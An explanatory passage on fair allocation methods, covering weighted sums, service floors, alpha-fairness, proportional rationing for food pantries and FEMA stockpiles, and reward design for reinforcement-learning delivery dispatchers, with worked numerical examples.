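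The jump occurs because the frontier, the line of best available combinations, is straight. If the frontier bends, a range of weights selects the combination at the bend. Suppose half of the far requests are in a village and take two hours each, and the other half are scattered and take four. The greatest total is now 80, with a far rate of 0.333. A planner can raise that rate to 0.5 by serving the whole village, which reduces the total to 70. Raising it further requires serving scattered customers, who take twice as long, and full maximin gives 0.533 with a total of 64. Any weight between 0.33 and 0.6 selects the village solution. Real regions contain customers at many different distances, so their frontiers bend in many places, but the planner still cannot tell from $\lambda$ alone where on the frontier the policy will end up.

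A frontier with an inward dent is worse for this method. Suppose a planner has only three plans to choose from.

| Plan | Total rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| R | 0.35 | 0.30 |

No value of $\lambda$ selects Q, because either P or R always has a higher weighted sum. But a planner who needs total service of at least 0.40 would want Q, because it has the highest minimum rate of the plans that meet that requirement.

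A guaranteed floor is easier to control. The planner sets a minimum rate for every region and then maximises total service subject to that minimum. In the van-hours example, any floor from 0.222 to 0.417 becomes the far region's rate, so the planner can reach every point on the line. Each 0.1 increase in the floor adds 6 requests served in the far region and removes 18 in the near one, so the total falls by 12.

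| Floor | Near rate | Far rate | Requests met | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.917 | 0.25 | 70 | 4.5% |
| 0.30 | 0.767 | 0.30 | 64 | 12.7% |
| 0.35 | 0.617 | 0.35 | 58 | 20.9% |
| 0.40 | 0.467 | 0.40 | 52 | 29.1% |

Planners can instead fix the loss in total service they will accept and then maximise the lowest rate. With a 10% limit, total deliveries must be at least 66 and the far rate can reach 0.283. This gives the same trade-offs as setting a floor, but suits an organisation that has to answer for its total output rather than for a promise to each region.

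A floor may be impossible to meet. If two vans break down and the fleet has only 80 hours, the highest rate both regions can reach together is 0.333, so no policy satisfies a floor of 0.35. The weighted sum always has a solution, though the planner may not like it. A planner who sets a floor therefore needs a rule for days when it can't be met, such as falling back on maximin, and has to say whether the floor applies to each day or to the average.

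### Maximin first, total second

Some planners first maximise the lowest rate, then choose the policy with the most total service among those that achieve that maximum. In the two-region example this is the same as maximin, because equal rates use all the van-hours and leave no other policy to choose. With more regions, the second step can protect total service much less than it seems to.

Suppose the vans also serve a mountain hamlet with ten requests, of which they can reach only two, at one hour each, and the fleet has 102 hours. The lowest rate then cannot exceed 0.2. The greatest-total plan gives the near and far regions rates of 1 and 0.222, both above that limit. A rule that maximizes the lowest rate first and the total second therefore selects that plan, and the price of fairness is zero. Without the hamlet, the same rule gave the far region a rate of 0.417.

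Leximin would set the hamlet's rate aside and then raise the far region's rate to 0.417 as before, with 23 fewer deliveries in total. When one region has a low ceiling that no policy can raise, the outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the tie-breaking rule. A planner who uses total service as the tie-breaker should either exclude such regions from the comparison or set a separate minimum rate for the remaining regions.

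Maximizing total service first and the lowest regional rate second, the opposite order, never reduces total service. It helps the worst-off region when several policies tie for the highest total, as they do if every request takes the same time. In the van-hours example, only one policy reaches the highest total, 73.3, so this order does not help the far region.

### α-fairness

A smoother compromise uses a single number, $\alpha\ge 0$, to express how strongly the planner dislikes inequality. For regions with equal demand, the planner maximises

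$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{r_j^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},$$

or the sum of the logarithms of the rates when $\alpha=1$. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the greatest total, $\alpha=1$ gives proportional fairness, and the result approaches max-min fairness as $\alpha$ grows without limit. If the regions differ in size, the planner has to multiply each term by the region's number of requests, or else $\alpha=0$ will maximise the plain sum of the rates instead of total service.

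The formula gives a small rise in region $j$'s rate a weight proportional to $r_j^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha=2$, for example, a region with half the rate of another gets four times the weight. In the van-hours example, a far request takes three times as many hours as a near one, so the planner moves hours to the far region until its weight falls to three times the near region's. The near rate is then $3^{1/\alpha}$ times the far rate, unless the near region reaches its maximum of 1 first.

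| α | Near rate | Far rate | Requests met | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.73 | 1 | 0.222 | 73.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.278 | 66.7 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.352 | 57.7 | 21.3% |
| 5 | 0.489 | 0.393 | 52.9 | 27.9% |
| 10 | 0.452 | 0.405 | 51.4 | 29.9% |
| No limit | 0.417 | 0.417 | 50 | 31.8% |

Unlike the weighted sum, $\alpha$-fairness moves gradually along the straight frontier once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.73. Most of the change happens at low values of $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 moves the far rate about halfway from its value under proportional fairness to the maximin level, while raising it from 5 to 10 hardly changes anything.

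α-fairness also responds to changes in cost, which a floor does not. Suppose road works raise the time for a far request from three hours to four. A planner with a floor of 0.3 has to keep the far rate there, and the total drops from 64 to 46, a loss of 34% compared with the new greatest total of 70. With $\alpha=2$, the far rate falls from 0.352 to 0.278 and the total from 57.7 to 50, so both regions bear part of the extra cost. A regional guarantee is meant to prevent just such a fall in the far rate, so the choice depends on whether the planner has made a promise or is balancing claims.

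Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, showed that in the worst case, the share of the greatest possible total that α-fairness guarantees for $n$ parties shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, and the guaranteed share of the best possible minimum shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/\alpha}$. For 100 parties, leaving out constant factors, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 roughly halves the guarantee for the total, from 0.10 to 0.05, and makes the guarantee for the worst-off about ten times larger, from 0.01 to 0.10. The two shares shrink at the same rate when $\alpha$ is about 1.62, but that is not a moral reason to choose this value.

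The usual complaint about the method is that nobody knows in advance which $\alpha$ suits an application. According to *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024), researchers generally solve the problem for several values of $\alpha$, calculate a fairness index for each result, and check whether any result offers an acceptable trade-off. They are then choosing among outcomes, and $\alpha$ only generates the candidates. For two regions, a planner could skip $\alpha$ and choose a far rate directly from the table of floors.

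Bertsimas and colleagues make a better case for fixing $\alpha$ beforehand. Their example is air traffic control, where bad weather forces the US Federal Aviation Administration to reassign landing and take-off slots among competing airlines. The airlines have opposing interests and the circumstances differ each time, so they would be unlikely to accept a balance recalculated from each day's data. They would have less to dispute if a single value were chosen once from the worst-case trade-off and applied to every storm.

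By contrast, a delivery company with stable regions and several months of records can estimate the van-hours per request in each region, calculate the whole frontier, and work out how many orders it would have to refuse to meet each possible guarantee. Managers, customers or a regulator can debate a proposal to serve at least 30% of far orders and make nine fewer deliveries a day overall. Few of them could judge a proposal to set $\alpha=1.3$, although it produces almost the same rates in the van-hours example.

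## Rationing a limited stock as demands appear

A mobile food pantry has to ration its load stop by stop, whereas a delivery company with months of records can work out its options before it chooses a rule. The Food Bank for the Southern Tier of New York sends out a truck every day to supply soup kitchens, pantries and individuals, according to *Sequential Fair Allocation of Limited Resources under Stochastic Demands* (2020). *Sequential Fair Allocation* (2021) explains that the staff decide how much to give each site when they arrive, without knowing the demand at later sites. Each decision is final if the truck does not turn back.

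The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) faced a similar problem in spring 2020, when states asked for medical supplies from the national stockpile as Covid-19 reached them at different times. Meeting every request in full would have favoured the states that the virus hit first. Manshadi and colleagues report that FEMA's initial formula gave states a fixed percentage of their estimated needs, but that the agency's inconsistent and opaque decisions frustrated state officials. The researchers looked for a rule that protects the worst-served recipient and is simple enough to explain.

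### Why no rule can match hindsight

Suppose a truck carries one unit to two sites, and three kinds of day are equally likely. Either neither site asks for anything, or only the first asks for one unit, or both ask for one unit. When the first site asks, the driver cannot tell whether the second will. If the driver leaves an amount $x$ there, the lowest fill rate is 1 on the day without demand, $x$ when only the first site asks, and the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$ when both ask. The expected worst rate is therefore

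$$\frac{1+x+\min(x,\,1-x)}{3}.$$

This equals 2/3 for every $x$ from 1/2 to 1, and less for smaller $x$. A driver who knew the day's demands would leave the whole unit at the first site when only that site has demand, and half when both do, which gives 5/6. No rule can close this gap, because the driver has the same information on both kinds of day when he or she must decide how much to leave.

The gap widens on longer routes. Suppose there are $n$ sites, and demand is equally likely to stop after any of them. Each site with demand needs the entire stock of one unit. The driver must plan an amount $y_i$ for site $i$ without knowing how many sites will follow, and the amounts can total at most 1. If demand stops after site $i$, the lowest rate is at most $y_i$, so the expected lowest rate is at most $1/n$. With hindsight, the driver would split the stock equally among the $i$ sites, for an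 expected lowest rate of $(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n)/n$. For 100 sites, the expected lowest rate is at most 0.010 without hindsight and about 0.052 with it.

Manshadi and colleagues use this example to prove that no rule can guarantee more than $1/\ln(n+1)$ of the hindsight result. They therefore state their guarantees in terms of scarcity, the average total demand divided by the stock.

### The proportional rule

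A driver who knew every demand would give all the sites the same fraction. Projected proportional allocation, the rule that Manshadi and colleagues propose, does the same with a forecast in place of the unknown demands. At each stop, the driver takes four steps:

1. Observe the site's demand, $d$.
2. Forecast the total demand at the remaining sites, $m$, using every demand seen so far that day.
3. With a stock of $s$ on the truck, leave the amount
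$$\min\left(d,\; s\,\frac{d}{d+m}\right).$$
4. Subtract that amount from the stock and drive on.

The driver needs only a forecast of average demand, not the probabilities of particular demands or the order of the remaining sites. The truck also cannot run out while the driver still expects demand ahead.

In the two-site example, when the first site makes a request, the second will ask for half a unit on average. The driver leaves 2/3 at the first site and keeps 1/3, which gives an expected worst rate of 2/3, the best possible. Leaving any amount from 1/2 to 1 would give the same expected worst rate, but leaving 2/3 also gives the highest worst expected rate, with both sites averaging 7/9 over the three kinds of day. Leaving 1/2 would lower the first site's average to 2/3, and leaving everything would lower the second site's average to 2/3.

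A stricter version caps each site's rate at the lowest so far that day, since a higher rate could not raise the day's minimum. Manshadi and colleagues decided against it. It can improve the expected worst rate in some cases, but its guarantee is the same, and it systematically disadvantages late sites.

### What the rule guarantees

Let $\mu$ be the scarcity and $n$ the number of sites. Whatever the probabilities of the demands, and however the demands depend on one another, the proportional rule achieves an expected worst rate of at least

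$$1-\frac{n\mu}{2(n+1)}\ \text{ if }\ \mu\le 1+\tfrac1n,\qquad \frac{n+1}{2n\mu}\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

It achieves a worst expected rate of at least $1-\mu/4$ if $\mu\le 2$, and $1/\mu$ otherwise. The second column of the table shows the rate every site could have if demand were certain to equal its average.

| Scarcity | Certain demand | Worst expected rate, any number of sites | Expected worst rate, 2 sites | 4 sites | Very many sites |
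|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.313 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.167 |

Uncertain demand lowers the guarantee most, compared with certain demand, when average demand equals the stock. With four sites, the guarantee is 40% lower at that point and 37.5% lower whenever scarcity exceeds 1.25.

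No other rule can have better guarantees for a given scarcity and number of sites. For the expected worst rate, the proof uses the route on which demand may stop after any site, with each request equal to $2\mu/(n+1)$ of the stock so that total demand averages $\mu$. Site $i$'s fill rate is $y_i(n+1)/(2\mu)$, and since the amounts $y_i$ sum to at most 1, the average over the $n$ possible endings is at most $(n+1)/(2n\mu)$. When scarcity is low, the proof adds days without demand. For the worst expected rate, suppose total demand is twice the stock with probability $\mu/2$ and otherwise zero. On the busy days at least one site's rate averages at most one half, so its overall average is at most $1-\mu/4$.

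The proof that the proportional rule reaches $1-\mu/4$ is also short. When a site reveals its demand, let $R=(d+m)/s$ be the expected remaining demand per unit of stock. The rule gives that site a rate of 1 or $1/R$, whichever is smaller. After a partial delivery, the expected demand ahead per unit of remaining stock is again $R$, and after a full delivery it is no higher. The average of $R$ therefore never rises above its starting value, $\mu$. The fill rate is always at least $1-R/4$, because

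$$\frac1R-1+\frac R4=\frac{(R-2)^2}{4R}\ge 0.$$

Averaging over all days gives every site an expected rate of at least $1-\mu/4$.

The proof for the expected lowest rate works backwards from the last site. At each site, either the stock is large enough to maintain the lowest rate so far, or the rule reduces that rate to $1/R$. Manshadi and colleagues show that in both cases the expected final lowest rate is at least a certain linear function of demand. They can then replace the uncertain demand with its average and move back one site.

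### A fixed target fill rate

FEMA's initial formula followed a simpler rule, in which the planner chooses a target fraction in advance and meets that fraction of every site's demand until the stock runs out.

Suppose a truck carries 100 units to three sites, and each site asks for 20, 50 or 80 units with equal probability. The average total is 150, so two thirds is a natural target. If the demands are independent and turn out to be 80, 20 and 50, the two rules give these results:

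| Site's demand | Proportional rule, units | Fill rate | Target of two thirds, units | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 44.4 | 0.556 | 53.3 | 0.667 |
| 20 | 15.9 | 0.794 | 13.3 | 0.667 |
| 50 | 39.7 | 0.794 | 33.3 | 0.667 |

The target did better because total demand was exactly average. After the first request for 80, the proportional driver still expected 100 more units of demand, so he or she planned for a total of 180.

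If the demands are perfectly correlated, a request for 80 units at the first site means 80 at all three. The proportional driver forecasts another 160 units of demand and delivers 33.3 units to each site, a service rate of 0.417. With a target rate of two thirds, the driver delivers 53.3 units to the first site, the remaining 46.7 to the second and none to the third.

Neither day shows which rule is better on average. The next table gives the expected worst rate over all possible days, with the target set at its best value in each case.

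| Demands | Proportional rule | Best fixed target | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.576 | 0.512 (target 0.556) | 0.698 |
| The same at every site | 0.694 | 0.444 (target 0.667) | 0.694 |

The proportional rule is better in both cases. When demands are the same everywhere, it matches the best allocation in hindsight because the first request reveals all the others. When demands are independent, the target of two thirds happened to suit the day with demands of 80, 20 and 50. If the sites had asked for 80, 80 and 20, that target would have left the last site with nothing, while the lowest rate under the proportional rule would have been 0.427.

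A fixed target becomes the better rule on a long route with independent demands, because high and low requests largely cancel out. With 300 such sites and 10,000 units, a target of 0.63 is too high on only about 2% of days, so the expected worst rate is at least 0.61. Under the proportional rule, the expected worst rate stays below 0.56 because demand at the last site may be higher than expected. The driver typically arrives there with about 33 units, enough to fill two-thirds of a demand of 50. If demand there is 80, the rate falls to about 0.42, even when total demand was predictable. The fixed target leaves about 5% of the stock in reserve on an average day, which is enough to cover such high requests.

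Manshadi and colleagues prove that, without any assumption about the pattern of demand, the best target guarantees an expected worst rate of only $1/(\mu+\sqrt{\mu^2+1})$. When average demand equals the stock ($\mu=1$), this is 0.414, compared with 0.6 for the proportional rule with four sites. They prove this by treating the target like a monopolist's price. A higher target gives a higher rate when it is met, but it is met less often, and in the worst case every target from 0.414 to 1 does equally badly.

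They also find that with many sites, the best target has the stronger guarantee if the standard deviation of total demand is below about 30% of its mean. This threshold is only a rough guide on short routes. For the three independent sites above, the standard deviation is 28% of the mean, but the proportional rule still did better.

### A simulated pandemic

Manshadi and colleagues tested the rules on a standard epidemic model in which people move from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered. An outbreak starts in the first of four equally large places along a line and spreads to the others, with peaks about three weeks apart. Each place requests supplies once, in proportion to its peak number of infections. The stock equals average total demand. Across 1,000 simulated epidemics, the standard deviation of total demand was 66% of the mean, and demands in different places were strongly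 correlated.

The table shows the expected worst rate when the planner's model of the epidemic was correct and when it was wrong. Exact optimisation means calculating the best decision for every possible history of demand.

| Rule | Correct model | Demand overestimated by about 25% | Demand underestimated by about 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.778 |
| Best fixed target | 0.544 | 0.469 | 0.544 |
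| Exact optimisation | 0.785 | 0.783 | 0.744 |
| Hindsight | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.831 |

With a correct model, the best target was 1, which means serving each place in full until the stock runs out. Overestimating demand lowered the chosen target to 0.492, and 22% of the stock went unused although people needed it. Underestimating demand hurt exact optimisation most, because it led to generous early deliveries that sometimes left a later place with almost nothing.

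In the simulation, an early outbreak reveals a lot about later ones, which favours an adaptive rule. The simulation also uses four equal places along a line, a far simpler setting than 50 states. But the results suggest that for correlated emergencies, a planner gains little from knowing more about future demand than its average.

### What the exact optimum looks like

Exact optimisation quickly becomes impractical when demands are correlated, because the planner needs a decision for every possible history. It can also produce decisions that are hard to defend. In an example from Manshadi and colleagues, scaled to a stock of 100, the first site asks for about 133 units and the second asks for either 133 or nothing, with equal probability. If the first request is slightly above 133, the optimal decision is to give the first site about 50 units. If it is slightly below, the optimal decision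 is to give it all 100. The expected worst rate is about 0.375 either way. The proportional rule gives the first site about 67 units in both cases, with almost no loss in the expected worst rate.

Gao and colleagues proved that when demands are independent, the route is fixed and possible demands span continuous ranges, the optimal policy has a threshold at every stop. Under their Forward objective, which ignores sites already visited, the driver meets a demand below the threshold in full and a higher demand only in part. Under the Ex-Post objective, which is the expected worst rate, a site with demand below the threshold gets the lowest rate so far that day, and a site with higher demand gets less. The threshold is zero when stock is very scarce. When the stock could cover the largest possible demands ahead, the driver never needs to go below full service under Forward, or below the lowest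 rate so far under Ex-Post.

With only two sites, the objectives coincide and the threshold is easy to calculate. Suppose the truck has 100 boxes and the second site's demand is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 80. The best policy is to meet the first site's demand in full up to about 52 boxes. At that point, the effects of giving the first site its last box balance on average. The box raises the day's lowest rate on the 46% of days when the remaining boxes cover the second site's demand, and lowers it on the other days. Under the proportional rule, the threshold is 50, which is the stock minus the second site's average demand.

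Above the threshold, the optimal policy has what Gao and colleagues call the equating property. The current site's rate equals the lowest rate at later sites for at least one possible course of future demand. Otherwise the driver could do better by leaving more or less stock at the current site. If demand at the first site is 80 boxes, the optimum is to leave about 60, a rate of 0.75. The second site would have the same rate if its demand were 53. The proportional rule leaves 61.5 at the first site, which makes the rates equal if demand at the second site is its average of 50. This explains why the simple rule comes close to the optimum here.

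### Which site to visit first

When the driver can choose the route, visiting unpredictable sites early helps. Suppose a truck carries 100 units, one site always asks for 50, and another asks for 20 or 80 with equal probability. A driver who starts at the unpredictable site learns the total demand before unloading anything and can give both sites the same rate, either 1 or 0.769, so the expected worst rate is 0.885. A driver who starts at the predictable site does best to leave 50 units there, but the remaining 50 may have to meet a demand of 80, which lowers the expected worst rate to 0.813.

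Gao and colleagues proved that under the Ex-Post objective and optimal allocation, a site with a known demand should come last. More generally, they recommend visiting sites in decreasing order of the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of demand divided by its mean. Under the proportional rule, they proved this order only for two sites with equal means or equal variances. The Forward objective has no such simple pattern. In one of their examples, two sites each demand 2 or 4 units and a third always demands 1. The third should come last if the truck carries 2 or 9 units, but second if it carries 8.

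A planner who cares only about the lowest fill rate among sites has little reason to optimise the route, but one who also wants equal rates has more reason to do so. In simulations with sites that differed, choosing the best route and the best amounts raised either max-min objective by at most 2%, compared with using the proportional rule on the worst fixed route. The same change reduced the gaps between sites' fill rates by up to 10%.

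The proportional rule did about as well as full optimisation when sites were visited in decreasing order of demand variation, and its gaps between sites' average service rates were up to 3% smaller. But the model leaves out driving time, and a truck that crosses the county to reach the least predictable site first may have fewer hours left for deliveries.

### Reversing the route

Ma and colleagues' plan to reverse a pantry's route on half the days relies on contention resolution, a technique for deciding on requests one at a time while guaranteeing everyone a chance of service.

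*Randomized Rounding Approaches to Online Allocation, Sequencing, and Matching* (2024) illustrates the basic problem with a mobile food pantry that visits a row of sites in a fixed order. Each site needs a unit of food with a known probability, independently of the others, and the driver wants to promise every site the same chance of an offer. The best policy has to involve chance, because always making an offer at the first site leaves too little for the others, while always skipping it gives that site no chance.

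If the pantry carries one unit and the sites need one unit a day on average, the driver can promise each site a one-half chance of being offered the unit. Earlier sites take the unit with probability at most one half, so it is still on board at least half the time when the driver reaches a given site. If it is, the driver flips a weighted coin to decide whether to offer it, with the weight set so that the overall chance of an offer is exactly one half.

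Reversing the route on some days raises the guarantee to 0.622. On a long route where each site rarely needs food, the driver offers the unit to the first site with probability 0.87 and to the last with probability 0.38, and swaps these probabilities on days when the route is reversed. Ma and colleagues proved that no method using the two directions can guarantee more in general. Visiting the sites in a completely random order would raise the guarantee to 0.632 but require much more driving.

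To ration a divisible stock, the planner first sets a desired average fill rate for each site and works out how to reach it with the least stock. That means serving the site only when its demand is below a cut-off, since a box raises the fill rate more when demand is small. The planner then scales down the average amounts to match the chances above. On the day, a site with demand below its cut-off gets its full demand, subject to the remaining stock and a limit calculated in advance. Every site receives at least 62.2% of its desired rate, provided that the total amount needed to reach the desired rates does not exceed the stock on average. If only complete deliveries count, the guarantee falls to one third.

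The cut-off helps most when demand is occasionally enormous. Suppose a truck carries ten boxes to ten sites, each of which asks for one box on 90% of days and 991 on the other 10%. Average total demand is 1,000 boxes. If the first site asks for one box, a driver who follows the proportional rule gives it about a hundredth of a box, to save stock for huge requests that rarely come. Serving only the small requests would give every site an average rate of 0.9. Manshadi and colleagues' guarantee still holds, but at a scarcity of 100 the guaranteed worst expected rate is only 0.01.

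Under Ma and colleagues' method, a site may get nothing on the days when it needs the most, which would be hard to justify in an emergency. The method also requires independent demands and the full probability distribution of demand at each site. It seems best suited to a regular food delivery round with good records.

### Sites that exaggerate

All these rules depend on sites reporting their demand honestly. In the example with 100 units and three sites, a first site that needs 80 units gets 44.4 under the proportional rule if it reports truthfully, and 61.5 if it claims to need 160. Manshadi and colleagues acknowledge that proportional rules can reward exaggeration, but argue that officials can verify needs in a pandemic or disaster and that US law punishes false claims. A food bank may not have either safeguard.

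*Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) studies rules that make honesty the best strategy without payments, while aiming for a high minimum fill rate. One simple way to remove the incentive to overstate demand is to cap every site at a third of the stock, because a larger claim does not raise the cap. But with true demands of 80, 20 and 50, the cap gives the first site a fill rate of only 0.417, compared with 0.556 under the proportional rule with honest reports, and leaves 13.3 units on the truck.

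## Rewarding each decision for raising the lowest rate

A driver who rations food can calculate each amount from a forecast, but a dispatcher of delivery vans has no such formula because every order affects the routes, the promises already made and the record of each region. Chen and colleagues therefore used simulated days to train a neural network to earn a high total reward, summed over its individual decisions. A reward of 1 for each accepted order works for total service, but a reward for raising the lowest regional rate is harder to choose because nobody knows until evening which region will be worst off.

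### The change in the lowest rate

The natural choice is to reward each decision with the change it makes to the lowest rate. Let $m_k$ be the lowest rate after the day's $k$-th request, with $m_0=0$. Over a day of $K$ requests, the rewards add up to

$$(m_1-m_0)+(m_2-m_1)+\dots+(m_K-m_{K-1})=m_K.$$

Every intermediate rate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes and only the final lowest rate remains. This is exact if the planner treats a region with no requests yet as having a rate of 0. Chen and colleagues first wrote their objective this way, weighting the change in the total rate by $1-\lambda$ and the change in the lowest rate by $\lambda$.

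A policy that maximises the average of this sum over many days maximises the expected lowest rate. Training on this sum therefore optimises for ex-post fairness, measured separately for each day.

The result also depends on giving early and late rewards the same weight. Many learning programs instead multiply each successive reward by a further discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1. The sum then becomes

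$$\gamma^{K-1}m_K+(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\gamma^{k-1}m_k.$$

These weights add up to 1, so the discounted sum is an average of the lowest rate over the whole day, with more weight on the morning. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 500 requests, the first 69 requests get half the weight and the final rate gets less than 1%. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a general method for objectives that are not sums, by adding information to the state and adapting the step reward. It avoids the difficulty by considering only undiscounted processes that end.

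### What the dispatcher has to remember

For regional rates, the extra information is two counts for each region, the requests made and the requests accepted. The rate alone is not enough. A region with 1 of 2 requests accepted and a region with 50 of 100 both have a rate of 0.5, but one more acceptance raises the first to 0.667 and the second only to 0.505. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, prove more generally that the next value of a running average depends on how many observations went into the current one.

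The counts make the problem much larger. A region that makes up to 100 requests can have 5,151 different pairs of counts, and one that makes up to 400 can have 80,601. Together they allow about 415 million combinations, even without including the time or the vans. Chen and colleagues include all the counts in their model, but they give the neural network each region's running acceptance rate instead, along with the time of day and details of the new order and the vans. The network has to estimate from the time of day how many requests each rate is based on.

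Alamdari and colleagues proved that a planner can track every recipient's standing with a fixed number of memory states if and only if a machine with finitely many internal states could compute that standing from the sequence of events. Counts meet this condition over a day with a known maximum number of requests, but not over an unlimited period. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) stores the full history, such as every job applicant and the decision on each. This takes far more memory than a few counts, but it lets a planner calculate several measures of fairness from the same record.

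### Why the exact reward trains badly

Chen and colleagues give an example with $\lambda=0.5$. Early in the day, the dispatcher has accepted the only request from region 1 and four of five from region 2. Another request arrives from region 1. Accepting it raises the total rate from 5/6 to 6/7 and leaves the lowest rate at 0.8, so the reward is 0.012. Refusing it cuts the total rate to 5/7 and region 1's rate to 0.5, which becomes the lowest, so the reward is −0.210.

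Late in the day, each decision changes the lowest rate very little. If the worst-off region has had 70 of 100 requests accepted, accepting the next one raises its rate by only 0.003. Earlier, with three of five requests accepted, it would have raised the rate by 0.067.

Yet in a region with 100 requests, each accepted order adds 0.01 to the evening's final rate, whether it comes first or last. The step reward is too large for the first acceptance, which can raise the region's rate from 0 to 1. Small reductions then cancel most of that reward as further requests enlarge the denominator. The rewards still add up to the correct total, but to estimate the value of an early decision, the network must accurately predict many small later changes.

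In one of their settings, Chen and colleagues plotted the reward in each minute of the day, averaged over 500 days, for a simple policy that did not plan ahead. The reward was large at the start of the day, then fell quickly and approached zero. Late decisions therefore gave the network almost no feedback, and its approximation errors could hide the little it received. During training, the service rates improved only briefly, then fluctuated around a flat trend.

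The next table shows how much worse the network did with this reward than with the replacement that Chen and colleagues adopted.

| City and fleet | Difference in total rate | Difference in lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| One region farther away, 3 vans | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| One region farther away, 5 vans | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| One region sparser, 3 vans | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| One region sparser, 5 vans | −0.06 | −0.03 |

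With about 500 requests a day, lowering the total rate by 0.20 means about 100 fewer deliveries a day. Both rates fell in all four settings, so the network learned worse policies rather than trading total service for fairness or the reverse. This happened even though its reward matched the stated objective exactly. Chen and colleagues do not explain why the loss varied so much between settings.

### A bonus for serving the region that is behind

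The replacement uses fixed denominators. Let $n_j$ be the number of requests the planner expects from region $j$ in a day, and $n$ the expected total. Before each decision, the program divides every region's accepted orders by $n_j$ and finds the region with the lowest result. The step reward is then

- $(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,n/n_j$ for accepting an order from that region,
- $1-\lambda$ for accepting an order from any other region,
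- 0 for a refusal.

Multiplying by $n$ puts the gain in the lowest rate in the same units as customers served. With $\lambda=0.5$ and expected demands of 100 and 400, accepting an order from the sparse region when its rate is lowest earns a reward of 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.0. Accepting one from the dense region when its rate is lowest earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 1.125. Any other acceptance earns 0.5.

While the sparse region is clearly behind, these rewards agree with the weighted objective. One more delivery there raises the lowest rate by 0.01 and is worth six deliveries in the dense region, in both the objective and the step reward. An acceptance earns the same reward at 2 pm as at 9 am if the same region is lowest. The record can also leave out refusals, because they no longer affect the reward. If demand does not exceed the expected numbers, this reduces the possible combinations from 415 million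 to 101 × 401 = 40,501.

Fixed denominators can send the bonus to the wrong region on days with unusual demand. Suppose the sparse region makes only 80 requests and the dispatcher accepts 40, while the dense region makes 400 and the dispatcher accepts 180. The true rates are 0.50 and 0.45, so the dense region is worse off. But the program divides by fixed denominators of 100 and 400, calculates rates of 0.40 and 0.45, and gives the bonus to the sparse region. Chen and colleagues suggest that such day-to-day variation may explain why fixed regional priorities sometimes did better in the city with a sparse region.

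A similar error could occur if customers in different regions order at different times of day. A suburb whose customers order mostly in the afternoon will count as the lowest region all morning, even if the dispatcher has accepted every order from it. A planner could correct this by dividing each region's accepted orders by the requests expected up to that hour, but then the denominators would again change during the day.

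The comparison in the table cannot show how much the fixed denominators helped, because Chen and colleagues also altered the reward for total service and replaced the reward for changes in the lowest rate with a bonus that follows a different rule. The different rule matters because the bonuses do not add up to the final lowest rate.

### Different rewards for the same result

A small case, worked by hand from the formulas, shows the difference. Suppose regions A and B have equal expected demand, the program treats A as the lowest when they tie, and the dispatcher accepts two orders from each. The final rates are the same whatever the sequence of acceptances. The table counts the bonuses and, for comparison, shows the rises in the lowest rate, measured in requests and calculated with the same fixed denominators.

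| Order of acceptances | Worst-region bonuses | Rises in the lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| A, A, B, B | 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| B, A, B, A | 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| B, B, A, A | 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |

The bonus favours keeping the rates level during the day, as ABAB earns more than AABB. The number of bonuses also depends on the tie-breaking rule, because one of ABAB and BABA earns twice as many as the other even though both alternate. When two equal regions finish with equal rates after $N$ acceptances, the number of bonuses can be anything from $N/2$ to $N$.

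The bonus can give a worse day a higher total reward than a better one. With $\lambda=0.5$ and two equal regions, an acceptance earns 1.5 with the bonus and 0.5 without it. The order BBAA earns 4.0, while the order ABA earns 4.5, although it serves one customer fewer and leaves region B with half the rate. A policy trained on the bonus therefore need not maximise the weighted sum of total service and the lowest rate, even if the training works perfectly.

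The per-decision reward also gives too much credit for fairness when the rates are level. In the city with expected demands of 100 and 400, one delivery to the sparse region followed by four to the dense region raises both rates by 0.01. With $\lambda=0.5$, the fairness reward for this should total 2.5. If ties go to the sparse region, all five deliveries earn a bonus and the total is 5.0. With ten equal regions served in strict rotation, the fairness reward can be ten times too large. Every acceptance then earns the bonus, so the fairness term rewards total service a second time.

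A preference for level rates can help or harm, depending on the service. It helps customers who order in the afternoon, because a dispatcher cannot neglect their region all day and make up for it in the last hour. Chen and colleagues found that their policy raised the lowest rate later in the day, though a policy with a higher lowest rate for the whole day would often do that anyway. The drawback is extra driving. A van may save time by serving one region in the morning and the other in the afternoon, but in the small example that plan earns 5.0, while alternating earns 6.0.

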